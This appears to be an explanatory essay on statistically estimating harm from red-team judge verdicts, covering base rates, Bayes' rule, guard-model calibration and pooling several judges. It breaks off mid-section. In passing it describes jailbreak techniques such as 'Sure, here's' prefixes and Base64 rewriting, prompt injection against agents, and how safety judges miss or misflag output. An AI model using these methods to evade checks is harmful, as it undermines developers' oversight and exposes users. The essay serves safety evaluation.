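# Estimating the probability of harm from uncertain red-team verdicts

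## What lies between a red-team transcript and a probability of harm

In AI safety, red teaming means attacking an AI model to find out whether it will produce harmful output. The attackers may be people or other AI models. They send prompts that ask for something the developer forbids, such as help building a phishing website, and they usually disguise the request, for instance by framing it as fiction or writing it in a cipher. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the model's training to refuse. A judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) then reads the transcripts and decides for each response whether the attack worked. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

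Developers publish attack success rates when they release models, and researchers use them to rank models and attacks. A rate of 8% means that a judge flagged 8% of the red-team responses, but the probability of harm can differ from that figure. Judges make mistakes, and when harm is rare, most of their flags can be mistakes. Even without those mistakes, the rate would measure harmful responses to red-team prompts, not how often ordinary conversations are harmful or how many people are hurt in a year. Medicine has long had the same problem with screening tests, and much of the vocabulary below comes from there.

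### What the judge decides

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe the parts of a jailbreak test in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The tester starts with a base prompt, which is the plain harmful request. An attack transforms it, perhaps by adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's" or by rewriting it in Base64, a way of encoding text. The model responds, and the judge scores the response 1 or 0. The "oracle" criterion is the verdict of an expert who applied the policy correctly. Nobody can consult an oracle on thousands of responses, so the judge stands in for it, but people still want to draw conclusions about the oracle's verdicts. Careful human labelling is the usual substitute for the oracle, and the harm rate is the share of outputs that are harmful by that standard.

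Most studies use a judge developed by someone else. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which 39 used trained classifiers, 35 used language-model judges and 13 used human annotators, often in combination. Fourteen papers matched phrases, counting a response as a success if it contained no wording such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

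The choice of judge can change the measured attack success rate a good deal. Wan and colleagues ran eight judges over identical responses, 520 from each of two Llama models (open models made by Meta) under the same automated attack. For the newer model, Llama-3, one judge gave a success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%. The first author, labelling by hand under a written guideline, got 5.0%. Part of the spread is error. OpenAI's moderation tool, which gave the 7.7% figure, flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the human labels did not count as successful attacks, and 32 of those looked like refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The judges also differ in what they count as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, which two judges flagged for violence and two others treated as harmless parody.

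A judge can also get the attack success rate right while misclassifying individual responses. In the same experiment, one language-model judge missed 16 of the 48 responses that humans had labelled harmful, and flagged 16 that they had not. Because these errors cancelled, its attack success rate over both models was 4.6%, the same as the human figure, even though a third of its flags were false.

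### Error rates, base rates and Bayes' rule

An invented case with round numbers makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A red team collects 2,000 responses from a model, and a judge flags 160 of them. The flag rate is 8%, and most papers would print that as the attack success rate. To learn how the judge errs, the team also runs it on a separate set of 500 outputs that people have labelled with care, 100 of them harmful and 400 harmless. Outputs with both a human label and a verdict from the judge form a calibration set. The counts come out like this:

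| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful by human label | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless by human label | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 110 | 390 | 500 |

The rows give the judge's error rates. Sensitivity, the probability that the judge flags a harmful output, is 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity, the probability that it does not flag a harmless output, is 380 of 400, or 95%. The false positive rate, the probability that it flags a harmless output, is the remaining 20 of 400, or 5%.

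The first column gives precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, which here is 90 of 110, or 82%. Precision depends on the base rate, which is how common harm is in a stated population before anyone sees a verdict. The base rate in the calibration set is 20% only because the team chose to include 100 harmful outputs among the 500. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats the sensitivity and specificity of a medical test as generally stable, while precision (called positive predictive value in medicine) changes with the prevalence of the disease.

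Take the same judge to a population in which 1% of outputs are harmful. Among 10,000 outputs there are 100 harmful ones, and the judge flags 90 of them. There are also 9,900 harmless ones, of which it flags 5%, or 495. That makes 585 flags, of which 90 are right. A flagged output is harmful with a probability of about 15%. Bayes' rule puts the calculation in general form:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

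With the numbers above, this is 0.009 ÷ 0.0585, or 0.154. With the same judge, the probability is 82% in one population and 15% in the other. A common mistake is to assume that because the judge flags 90% of harmful outputs, a flagged output is 90% likely to be harmful.

When harm is rare, a judge must be very accurate for most of its flags to be right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about tools that predict violent re-arrest, uses the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. At a base rate of 1%, that ratio must reach 99 for half of the flags to be right. The judge in the example has a ratio of 18. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, assumes a higher base rate of 8%, but two of the models it tested, Qwen3-8B-Instruct and Gemma3-27B, still raised more false flags than true ones.

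In real campaigns, the share of flags that are confirmed on review varies widely. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used a fast automated scorer to flag apparent successes, then sent them to a panel of five models from five vendors and kept only those that at least four called harmful. For attacks on a single target, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 54.4% of the flags from one attack method and 15.5% from another. The panel also makes mistakes, so these percentages are not true precisions, but neither could have been predicted from the number of flags alone.

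The flag rate includes both correct and incorrect flags. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected attack success rate as sensitivity times the harm rate, plus the false positive rate times the share of harmless responses. A judge with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 100 of 2,000 responses from a model that never produced anything harmful. The 160 flags in the example therefore cannot serve as a count of harmful responses, but a team that knows the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate can solve the equation for the harm rate.

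However, the error rates have to be the judge's false-flag and miss rates on each model, because overall accuracy can hide differences between them. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models with the same true success probability, 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge's mistakes are mostly false flags on the first model and mostly misses on the second, so the expected attack success rates are 60% and 46%. A reader comparing those rates would wrongly conclude that the second model is safer.

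### Harm per response, prompt, campaign, conversation and year

Even with a perfect judge, "the probability of harm" could mean several things. In the running example, it means the chance that one response drawn at random from the 2,000 is harmful.

Harm per prompt is the chance that a prompt gets a harmful response at least once in a stated number of tries. Suppose the 2,000 responses were 20 answers to each of 100 prompts. The 160 flags could all come from eight prompts whose answers were flagged every time, or be spread over all 100 prompts at one or two each. The flag rate per response is 8% either way, but the share of prompts with at least one flag is 8% in the first case and 100% in the second.

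Repetition alone can turn a low success rate into a high one. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported 89% success for their own method and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from choosing among 392 responses per prompt, and the 31% came from a single response per prompt. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

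An attack campaign is a sustained effort towards one goal, in which the attacker may change the prompt as often as they like. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety document that accompanies the model) gives results for both single attempts and campaigns. They come from a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read during a task. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, it succeeded in only 2.68% of attempts, but still at least once in 27 scenarios.

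The formula for repeated tries can't derive the campaign rate from the per-attempt rate. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 had the same independent 9.26% chance of success, attacks would almost certainly have succeeded in all 40 scenarios, but they failed in nine. Some scenarios are much harder to break than others, and an average over attempts doesn't show this, so the campaign rate has to be measured separately.

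Two tests in the same document can score different units. In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts the model as successful at a budget of n attempts only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n. For simulated conversations about mental health, the same card reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. On this measure, a conversation in which one of the model's 20 messages is harmful scores 95%, although the conversation as a whole went wrong.

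The rate of harm per deployed conversation is another separate quantity, because most users are not attacking the model. OpenAI built its hardest tests around cases that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, measures misbehaviour in real ChatGPT use in cases per 100,000 turns.

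The last quantity is harm in the world per year, which is what the public and regulators mostly care about. It depends on how many conversations take place and on what people do with the output. It can be measured as the expected number of incidents or as the chance of at least one. If one conversation in ten million led to an injury, the rate per conversation would look negligible, but a service with a billion conversations a year would have about 100 expected injuries a year and would be almost certain to have at least one.

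### The chain of inference

Getting from the 160 flags to a statement about the world takes a series of steps, and a new uncertainty enters at each.

1. The team decides what counts as harmful. Reasonable people draw the line in different places, as with the pirate story, and more data will not settle the matter.

2. The team chooses prompts and attacks. Its 2,000 responses reflect a selection from everything an attacker might try, and the selection may be poor. Among 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The strength of the attacker matters at least as much: when Anthropic reported results for a better-trained version of its automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios, the success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 went from 9.26% to 56.87%.

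3. The model responds. It may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a second run would produce another 2,000 responses and probably not 160 flags. This is ordinary sampling error, and a simple confidence interval around the flag rate covers nothing else.

4. The judge gives its verdicts. Some of the 160 flagged responses are harmless, and some of the 1,840 others may be harmful.

5. The team corrects the flag rate for the judge's errors. It knows those errors only from the calibration set, where the sensitivity of 90% rests on 100 outputs and the false positive rate of 5% on 400. The judge may also err differently on the campaign's responses than it did on the calibration set.

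6. Someone carries the corrected rate over to deployment. Real users send a different mix of prompts, and real attackers work under different conditions. Anthropic's automated attacker trained on the very scenarios it was tested on and had many attempts at each, whereas attackers outside usually do not know the target deployment and risk detection each time they try.

7. Someone estimates how often harmful outputs lead to actual harm. A harmful response may reach a person who was only curious, or one who could have found the same text elsewhere, or one who goes on to use it. The judge's verdict describes the response and carries little information about which of these people received it.

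## What one uncertain verdict says about one output

Many judges give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The score often comes from a guard model, a language model trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to get a probability from a guard model. The method takes the model's raw scores for writing "safe" and "unsafe" as its next word and rescales them to sum to one. A general-purpose model can also write "80% harmful" if the prompt asks for a percentage.

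A score of 0.8 can mean at least three things. It may be a calibrated probability, so that 80% of the outputs with that score are harmful, though this may not hold in a population with a different base rate. It may measure the strength of the evidence, which someone still has to combine with a base rate to get a probability of harm. Or it may reflect uncertainty about what the verdict was. For example, a judge's written reasoning might break off before the conclusion, leaving the team 80% sure that the judge was about to flag the response.

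The choice of interpretation matters a great deal when harm is rare. At a base rate of 1%, a score of 0.8 that is calibrated for that population means an 80% chance of harm. If the 0.8 is instead a measure of the strength of evidence, the chance is about 4%. If it reflects doubt about the verdict, the chance is 3% or 12%, depending on what the 80% already includes.

### Adjusting a score to another base rate

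The calculation is shortest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 80% is odds of 4, and a probability of 1% is odds of 1/99. In this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds of harm after the evidence = odds of harm before it × likelihood ratio

A flag from the judge in the running example has a likelihood ratio of 18. At a 1% base rate, it raises the odds that the output is harmful from 1/99 to 18/99, which is the same 15% probability as before.

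Suppose a judge's scores are calibrated on a set of outputs of which half are harmful. The prior odds of harm in that set are 1, and a score of 0.8 raises them to 4, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 4. In a population where 1% of outputs are harmful, the prior odds are 1/99, and the same score raises them to 4/99, a probability of 3.9%.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the general formula, which multiplies the probability of each class by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescales the results to sum to one. For the score of 0.8, the harmful class gets 0.8 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.016 and the harmless class gets 0.2 × 0.99/0.5 = 0.396. The adjusted score is 0.016 ÷ 0.412, or 3.9% again. The paper's motivating example is a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people, so a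 model trained on it gives wrong probabilities for the general population. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves the two-class version and suggests training on a half-and-half set when the base rate is not yet known, because the adjustment can come later.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, a guard model that estimates the likelihood ratio directly. The model hides some of the words in a response and measures how well it can fill them in, once assuming the response is unsafe and once assuming it is safe. The difference between the two log probabilities estimates the log of the likelihood ratio. Lek and colleagues convert this estimate into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe responses are equally common, so a score of 0.8 means a likelihood ratio of 4. A user with a better base rate can add its log odds to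 the estimate before converting, as *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) does for detection systems in general.

Most judges come with no such statement of the base rate behind their scores. The table shows how much the probability of harm depends on that base rate. Each row takes a score of 0.8, calibrated on a set with a different base rate, and adjusts it for a population where 1% of outputs are harmful.

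| Base rate where the 0.8 is calibrated | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 3.9% |
| 20% | 16 | 14% |
| 5% | 76 | 43% |
| 1% | 396 | 80% |

An analyst who always treats 0.8 as a likelihood ratio of 4 is right only in the top row. In the bottom row, the score already accounts for the 1% base rate, so multiplying odds of 4 by 1/99 counts the base rate twice and turns a correct 80% into 3.9%. The analyst has used a posterior (a probability that already combines evidence and base rate) as if it were a likelihood. The opposite mistake is to leave a score at 0.8 when it came from a set that was half harmful, which ignores the new base rate.

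Nobody can tell from the number alone which row applies. Wang (1993), in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, argues more generally that different background knowledge can lead to the same probability, so the probability can't show what went into it. It therefore helps to record the base rate along with the scores.

A team with a calibration set can also measure the likelihood ratio without assuming that the judge's score is an accurate probability. Suppose the judge gives scores near 0.8 to 12 of the 100 harmful outputs in the running example's calibration set and to 12 of the 400 harmless ones. Those rates are 12% and 3%, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 12 outputs of each kind.

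All of this assumes that only the base rate has changed, so that harmful outputs still look like the earlier harmful ones and harmless outputs like the earlier harmless ones. *Shift Happens* (2021) contrasts this case with unknown changes in the relationship between outputs and labels, which are generally hard to correct for. Red teaming can easily cause such a change. The harmless outputs in a calibration set may be mostly plain refusals, while an attack produces half-answers and parodies. If 10% rather than 3% of those harmless outputs score near 0.8, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.2, and the probability of harm at a 1% base rate falls from 3.9% to 1.2%.

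Lek and colleagues showed one way this can happen. They paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked the guards to judge only the response. The average harm score from Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's guard model, was 0.39 higher with the unsafe prompt. The increase was 0.10 for LLaDA-Guard and less than 0.01 for Google's ShieldGemma. Nearly all red-team prompts ask for something harmful, so a guard like Qwen3Guard will probably score harmless responses higher in a campaign than in a calibration set with many ordinary prompts.

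### When the verdict itself is in doubt

*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) works through a medical case with the same error rates as the judge in the running example. A disease affects 1% of people. The test is positive for 90% of those who have it and for 5% of those who don't. Someone reads a patient's result in the dark and is 80% certain that it was positive. The problem is to find the probability that the patient has the disease.

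A definite positive would make it 15.4% and a definite negative 0.1%. Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, averages these two figures, using the certainties as weights:

0.8 × 15.4% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 12.3%

Virtual evidence, a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, treats the glimpse in the dark as a second, imperfect test of what the first test showed. The glimpse is four times as probable if the result was positive as if it was negative, and the calculation follows that through to the disease:

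1. For a person with the disease, the weight of the glimpse is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.
2. For a person without it, the weight is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23.
3. The likelihood ratio is 0.74 ÷ 0.23, or 3.2. Multiplied by the prior odds of 1/99, it gives a probability of 3.1%.

The two methods give a positive result different probabilities after the glimpse. Before the glimpse, the probability is 5.85%, the share of all tests that come out positive. Jeffrey's rule sets it to 80%, regardless of what it was before. Virtual evidence multiplies its odds by 4, which raises it only to about 20%. Virtual evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 64 to reach 80%.

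Suppose the judge reads 10,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful, and flags 585. A faulty script then extracts the verdicts from the judge's written reasoning, getting 80% of both flags and non-flags right. It reports 468 of the real flags as flags, along with 1,883 of the 9,415 non-flags. Of these 2,351 reported flags, 74 (3.1%) belong to harmful outputs. Virtual evidence gives the right answer here because the 80% describes only how reliable the script is.

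Suppose instead that someone checks a large sample of the reported flags by hand and finds that 80% of them really were flags. That figure already reflects how rare flags are. If the extraction errors are unrelated to whether the output is harmful, then 80% of the outputs reported as flagged have a 15.4% chance of being harmful and the other 20% have a 0.1% chance, so Jeffrey's rule correctly gives 12.3%.

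The same choice comes up when the 0.8 is about harm itself. Jeffrey's rule then sets the probability of harm to 80% and discards the earlier base rate, which is right if the score is calibrated on this population. Pearl's method of virtual evidence treats the score as a likelihood ratio of 4 and gives 3.9%, which is right if the score is calibrated on a set in which half the outputs are harmful. Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correcting a belief and Pearl's method as improving it, and admits that this guidance remains vague. The choice is clearer for a judge's scores, because a calibration set can show which description fits.

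The two methods also differ in what a judge should report when it has learned nothing about harm from the response. Under virtual evidence, it should report 0.5, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the prior probability of harm unchanged. Under Jeffrey's rule, it should report the prior itself, which is 0.01 where 1% of outputs are harmful. A judge that reports 0.5 whenever it can't tell is therefore not giving probabilities for that population.

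Only Jeffrey's rule gives a result that depends on the order of the reports. Suppose two people try to reconstruct the same lost verdict, and one is 80% sure that it was a flag while the other is 30% sure. Under Jeffrey's rule, each report replaces the one before, so the probability of harm is 4.7% if the 30% report comes last and 12.3% if the 80% report does. If the two people err independently, virtual evidence multiplies the likelihood ratios, 4 and 3/7, and gives 1.6% in either order. Replacing the earlier report makes sense if whoever reports last has already taken the other person's opinion into account, but otherwise it discards evidence.

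Specialists don't agree on these calculations either. In *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, Jacobs (2024) asked about a hundred colleagues in AI and medical statistics about a disease test with two positive results and one negative, and 17 replied. They split into two groups over how likely those results were. One group treated each test as if it were on a new person, while the other treated all three as tests of the same person. Some switched approach when they calculated the probability of disease.

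### Averaging scores and counting flags

The harm rate over a campaign usually matters more than the probability that one response is harmful. If the scores are calibrated for the campaign's responses, their average estimates the harm rate, even if we can't tell which responses are harmful. Among 100 responses that each have a 20% chance of being harmful, about 20 are harmful.

Suppose the judge in the running example gives calibrated scores, and its 160 flags are the responses that score 0.2 or more. The 2,000 responses might then look like this:

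| Score | Responses | Harmful responses expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 24 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 140 | 7 |
| 0 | 1,700 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 70 |

The average score is 3.5%, the same as the expected harm rate. Counting the responses that score above a threshold instead gives an estimate of 8% at a threshold of 0.2, 3% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.9. The count is correct only when there are as many harmless responses above the threshold as harmful ones below it. At 0.2, there are 97 harmless responses above and 7 harmful ones below, so the count is 90 too high. At 0.5, there are 17 harmless responses above and 27 harmful ones below, so the count is 10 too low.

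Averaging the scores gives the wrong rate of harm if the judge was calibrated on data with a different base rate. If the same judge had been calibrated on a set in which half the responses were harmful, the 100 responses that now score 0.20 would score 0.87, and the average over the campaign would be 11.5% instead of 3.5%.

When the new base rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the scores. They start with the old base rate and average the scores, then adjust every score to that average as the new base rate, and repeat both steps until the average stops changing. In the example, the estimate goes from 50% to 11.5%, 6.1%, 4.6% and 4.0%, and settles at 3.5%. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) confirms that, apart from sampling error, this procedure finds the true base rate when only the base rate has changed.

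Real classifiers' scores are only roughly calibrated, even on the population they were trained on. In a simulation by Saerens and colleagues, a neural network trained on equal numbers of examples from two classes led to an estimate of 21.4% when one class's true share was 20%, and 14.7% when it was 10%. An error of nearly five percentage points would be far too large when estimating a harm rate of 1%.

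Rare harms are also hard to estimate if the judge uses round numbers. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which turns police crash reports into probabilities, proves that calibration is impossible when the event is rarer than the smallest positive score times the share of cases that score above zero. If a judge answers only in steps of 0.1 and gives 85% of responses a zero, the other 15% score at least 0.1, so the average is at least 1.5%. If the true harm rate is 1%, that average is too high, however well the judge ranks the responses.

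### How well calibrated judges' scores are

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It groups verdicts by the judge's confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. A judge that is 95% confident on average and right 80% of the time has a gap of 15 percentage points.

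Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public test sets. WildGuard had the lowest average error for judging prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for judging responses, at 11.4%. Several of the guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, which was higher than their accuracy justified.

More recent guards do somewhat better. Lek and colleagues tested 13 guards on seven test sets and found average calibration errors from 8.75% for their own LLaDA-Guard to 25.8% for the smaller of two IBM guards. The largest Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe examples above safe ones, but its calibration error was 13.8%. Errors also varied widely between test sets. Meta's Llama Guard 3 had an error of 2.5% on one set of responses and 26.6% on another. Some of this spread must come from the base rates, since one of the seven sets contained only harmless prompts,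 where any score above zero is too high.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports a much lower error, 4.3%, for ResponseGuard, which gives a score without writing out any reasoning. Temperature scaling, which divides the log odds of every score by the same constant, reduced the error to 1.5%. Na compared ResponseGuard with a guard that reasons at length before its verdict, and 99.8% of that guard's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. Averaging such scores is no better than counting flags. Such scores also leave almost no room to choose a stricter threshold. When Na allowed false flags on only 1% of harmless cases, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its sensitivity.

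Temperature scaling helps with overconfidence, but it leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5, so it can't adjust for a new base rate. That adjustment requires adding a constant to the log odds. A low calibration error can also be misleading when harm is rare. If 40 of 2,000 responses score 0.8 and only half of them are harmful, the gap of 30 percentage points in that group adds 0.6 points to the overall error. A team that wants to rely on scores of 0.8 has to check the responses that got those scores.

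Calibration is often worse under attack. On a set of jailbreak prompts, Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard classified well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 92.8%, but had a calibration error of 34.9%. The guards were generally better calibrated on responses to such prompts than on the prompts themselves. Calibration also depended on which model wrote the responses. The original Llama Guard's error was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar, another open model. A team that checks calibration on one model's outputs may therefore learn little about calibration on the next model it tests.

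*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most discouraging results. It compares judges' scores with 6,642 human labels of responses to attacks, on a scale from 1 for an outright refusal to 5 for full compliance. One test measures how often a judge scores a harmful response higher than a harmless one. A judge that guessed would do so half the time. One judge, JailJudge, did so 48% to 64% of the time on responses from Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the attack. Moving the threshold did not help, and individual judges' scores had no consistent relation to the human ratings.

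These figures come from a difficult sample, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had scored above 0.5, which excluded most plain refusals. JailJudge would probably separate harmful from harmless responses better over a whole campaign. Within this sample, though, a JailJudge score has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it barely changes the probability of harm. Recalibration can't fix this, because a judge that can't tell harmful responses from harmless ones is calibrated only if it gives every response the base rate.

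## Combining the verdicts of several judges

When one judge's verdict carries little information about harm, a red team can have other judges assess the same response, as Franco did with a panel of five models. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

### When judges err independently

Suppose three judges each have the error rates from the running example, a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose also that their errors are independent given whether the output is harmful. Then if one judge wrongly flags a harmless output, the others are no more likely to flag it, and if one judge misses a harmful output, the others are no more likely to miss it.

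All three judges flag a harmful output with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and a harmless one with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125. The likelihood ratio of three flags is 0.729 ÷ 0.000125, or 5,832, which is 18 × 18 × 18. Multiplying likelihood ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so the ideal rule for independent judges is a sum:

log odds of harm after the verdicts = log odds before them + sum of the log likelihood ratios of the verdicts

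At a base rate of 1%, three flags raise the odds from 1/99 to 5,832/99, a probability of 98%. The lack of a flag is also evidence. A judge leaves 10% of harmful outputs and 95% of harmless ones unflagged, so the lack of a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 0.105.

| Judges that flag the output | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,832 | 98% |
| 2 | 34 | 26% |
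| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001% |

If the three judges are copies of one judge and always give the same verdict, the second and third flags add nothing. The likelihood ratio stays at 18 and the probability of harm at 15%. Real panels usually fall between these two cases.

### Voting and weighting

Majority vote flags an output if more than half of the judges do. With the three independent judges above, it has a sensitivity of 97.2% and a false positive rate of 0.7%, which is better than any of them alone. But it treats two flags the same as three, even though at a 1% base rate the probability of harm is 26% with two flags and 98% with three.

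Majority vote also gives a poor judge the same weight as a good one. Accuracy-weighted voting weights each judge in proportion to its accuracy, so two judges with 60% accuracy can still outvote one with 90%. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) gives the best weights for independent judges when both answers are equally likely beforehand. A judge with accuracy p gets the weight log[p/(1 − p)], so one judge with 90% accuracy outvotes five with 60%. A judge with 30% accuracy gets a negative weight, and its reversed vote is as useful as the vote of a judge with 70% accuracy.

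These weights require known accuracies, and a calibration set gives only estimates. Li therefore uses a Bayesian one-coin model, in which each judge has a single unknown accuracy, like the bias of a coin. The model initially treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If a judge has given c correct verdicts out of n, its next vote has a likelihood ratio of (c + 1)/(n − c + 1). A judge that was right 9 times out of 10 gets a ratio of 5, and one that was right 90 times out of 100 gets 8.3. A judge with no record gets a ratio of 1, so its vote has no effect.

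The one-coin model, which describes each judge by a single accuracy, is a problem when harm is rare. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a judge that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The model would therefore treat this judge's "harmless" verdicts as strong evidence of harmlessness, although the judge gives the same verdict to harmful outputs. Estimating sensitivity and specificity separately avoids this mistake.

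Li tested the model on four benchmarks in which judges pick the better of two responses, then recalibrated the combined probabilities on labelled examples. Recalibration can correct some of the overconfidence from assuming independence. After it, using every judge gave better probabilities than using only the five most accurate. On one benchmark with 174 judges, the logarithmic loss (a penalty that grows with confidence in a wrong answer) was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the best five. Weak judges helped partly because their disagreement showed which cases were difficult.

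### Estimating error rates without labels

The Dawid-Skene model, which dates from 1979, estimates the judges' error rates and the true labels together, without any human labels. It usually works by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two calculations:

1. Start with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as the truth, and calculate the base rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
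3. Use those figures and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each output is harmful.
4. Recalculate the base rate and error rates, counting an output with a 70% probability of harm as 0.7 of a harmful output and 0.3 of a harmless one. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the figures stop changing.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, use a Bayesian method to estimate the base rate and each judge's two accuracies. The method starts with a probability distribution for each of these quantities and ends with one that shows how uncertain the estimate is. If a team has human labels, it can use them to help set the starting distributions.

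The method depends heavily on the judges erring independently. Three judges can produce eight patterns of yes and no, whose frequencies provide seven separate numbers. The model also has seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the base rate. That leaves almost nothing to test whether the judges err independently. Suppose three copies of one judge flag the same 160 of the 2,000 red-team responses. The majority vote labels those 160 harmful, so every judge appears to have made no mistakes, and the procedure stops at an estimated harm rate of 8%.

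Some versions also fix the base rate in advance. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2025) describes one that sets it at 50%. With the three independent judges above, two flags out of three would then mean a 97% chance of harm, compared with 26% at a base rate of 1%. In that paper's tasks, which involved checking answers and predicting which response people prefer, Dawid-Skene did better than majority vote.

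### Pooling probability scores

When judges give scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts, combining them requires a pooling rule. Linear pooling averages the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, averages the log odds and converts the result back into a probability. The two rules can differ greatly when one score is very low. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of 0.001 and 0.5, which have a logarithmic pool of about 0.03. Their linear pool is 0.25. A single score of exactly 0 makes the logarithmic pool 0 whatever the other judges report, which is dangerous with judges that give many zeros.

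Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, argue that the right rule depends on how the scores came about. Averaging is right when only one of the scores applies and nobody knows which. This could happen if two judges use different definitions of harm and the team can't tell which one the policy intends. Logarithmic pooling suits judges that repeat the same evidence, since it combines two scores of 0.8 into 0.8. When two judges have independent evidence, the right rule is to multiply their odds and divide once by the prior odds, because each score already includes the base rate.

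The table applies these rules to scores of 0.3 and 0.8.

| How the two scores arose | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Only one applies, and each is equally likely to be the right one | 55% |
| Both rest on largely the same evidence | 57% |
| Independent evidence, both calibrated at a 50% base rate | 63% |
| Independent evidence, both calibrated at a 1% base rate | 99.4% |

The last figure is high because even a report of 0.3 is strong evidence of harm when only 1% of outputs are harmful. If two judges each report 0.3 in that population, based on independent evidence, the combined probability of harm is 95%. Both kinds of averaging would give 30%.

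Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best use of the forecasters' information. They recommend extremising, which pushes the average further from the long-run mean. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) instead defines extremising as a push away from one half, and shows that a small push usually helps but is not guaranteed to. The choice of reference point matters for rare harms, because pushing 0.3 away from a base rate of 1% raises it, while pushing it away from one half lowers it.

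### Nine judges, two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how independent language-model judges are of one another. The panel had nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In two of the datasets, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it picks the likelier explanation of two events. Every item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

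For each judge, Kohli recorded which items it got wrong, then calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are wrong on exactly the same items. The mean correlation gives the number of effective votes, through a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × mean error correlation]

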